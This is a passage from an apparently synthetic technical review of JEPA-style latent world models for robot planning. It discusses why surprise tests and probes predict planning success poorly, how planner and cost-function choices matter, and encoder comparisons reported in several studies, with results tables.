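On PushT, all three models pass the surprise test, but their planning scores differ by up to 18 points. On OGBench-Cube, the model that shows no significant surprise plans slightly better than the one that does. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but these results show that passing the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for good planning.

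Probing results don't predict planning performance well here either. In TwoRoom, a linear probe reads the dot's position from LeWorldModel's features as accurately as from PLDM's, and far more accurately than from DINO-WM's, yet LeWorldModel plans worst of the three. Maes and colleagues suggest that the predictor or the planning procedure is the cause.

A network's success rate can depend heavily on the planning procedure, even when whatever it has learned about objects stays the same. The same LeWorldModel network solved 96% of PushT trials with the cross-entropy method, 84% with Adam (a method that follows the slope of the cost function), and only 26% with the simplest method of that kind.

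Planning results also depend on when the planner measures the distance to the goal. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that plan a long sequence of actions but execute only the first part before planning again. Such a planner usually scores the end of the full sequence, a point it never directly reaches. Scoring the end of the executed part instead fixed the poor results of LeWorldModel-style models on PushT and TwoRoom. Poor planning can therefore come from the cost function even when the predictions are good.

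Surprise tests can also be too easy to distinguish between the models they compare. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) tests two action-conditioned models of outdoor robot video on ordinary clips and clips with artificial disruptions. Both models reached the ceiling, so the paper compares the gap between each model's errors on the two kinds of clip. Nobody has shown that a larger gap leads to better plans.

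### Which features help a planner

If a surprise score doesn't identify good planners, experiments that vary one component at a time may show what does. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, started from DINO-WM and changed its encoder, predictor, training and search method in turn. Their best choices were:

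| Component | Simulated navigation | Handling objects, real-robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large |
| Predictor depth | 6 layers | 12 layers |
| Steps predicted ahead in training | 2 | 6 |
| Frames of context in training | 3 | 5 |
| Search | Cross-entropy method | Cross-entropy method |
| Distance | L2 | L2 |

The model that combined these choices did better than DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC at navigation and at handling objects. Terver and colleagues also tried V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 as encoders, but the DINO image encoders did better. DINO's features may preserve the exact location of things better, and probes recover rather little local detail from V-JEPA 2. The researchers also used the video encoders in an unusual way, giving them each frame twice as a two-frame video, which removes the motion information that a longer clip would supply.

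A surprise test would probably not have shown which encoder was better, because DINO-world, a predictor built on DINOv2 features, scores about as high on IntPhys as the V-JEPA models. Terver and colleagues tried context lengths of up to 14 frames, but 3 to 5 worked best. These tasks apparently don't require a long memory, so a planner's success on them is weak evidence that it would remember a hidden object.

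Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked in *Reconstruction or Semantics?* whether features designed to reconstruct an image are as useful for robots as features designed to describe what is in it. They trained the same kind of diffusion model on about 60,000 robot demonstrations, changing only the encoder. Three encoders were made for reconstruction, and the other three were V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO (a relative of DINOv2) and SigLIP 2 (an encoder trained on images with captions).

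One test gave the planner a start and an end taken from a real robot sequence and measured how far its chosen actions were from the real ones. The other ran OpenVLA, an existing robot-control model, inside each diffusion model's predicted world. Two vision-language models then judged whether OpenVLA completed its tasks.

| Encoder | Purpose | Action error, 1 step | Action error, 4 steps | Task success in the predicted world |
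|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Reconstruction | 0.111 | 0.612 | 16.9% |
| VA-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.097 | 0.543 | 17.5% |
| Cosmos | Reconstruction | 0.112 | 0.661 | 24.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Description | 0.084 | 0.424 | 34.4% |
| Web-DINO | Description | 0.090 | 0.474 | 21.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Description | 0.082 | 0.523 | 32.5% |

V-JEPA 2.1 has the lowest error over four steps and is close to the best over one. The reconstruction encoders did well on measures of image quality, so image quality is a poor guide to how useful a prediction is. The action errors are better evidence for planning than the success rate in a predicted world, which could be high because the model predicts success where the action would have failed, for instance by showing a cup jump into a gripper that narrowly missed it.

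These results are more favorable to a V-JEPA encoder than Terver and colleagues' are. One possible reason is that Terver and colleagues tested only V-JEPA 2.1's predecessors, and local detail is harder to read from those models' features. But the two groups also used different predictors and tests, so the encoder may not explain the difference.

Adding physical information to the features sometimes helps planning. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse but omit physical quantities that a planner needs. Training the encoders to include such quantities raised planning success, especially when training data were scarce.

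The same idea made planning worse with V-JEPA 2. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the encoder frozen and added a loss to make the position of the robot's hand, which a planner plainly needs, easier to read from the predicted features. On a stacking task, this cut the error in the hand's position from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but planning success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. With 1,000 trials, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). Changes to the cost function did not restore the original success rate. The paper treats V-JEPA 2 as an exception and leaves the cause unresolved.

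No study seems to have compared scores on IntPhys or similar benchmarks with planning success across a range of models. *VIScore* shows that a quick diagnostic can predict planning success, with a correlation of 0.90 across all the models it covers. The diagnostic examines the encoder, the predictor, the planner and how much error the task tolerates, but it does not measure surprise at impossible events. *PhiJEPA* (2026) comes closer to the problem of hidden objects because it tests planning on PushT with both complete and partly covered images, but none of its six encoders is a V-JEPA model.
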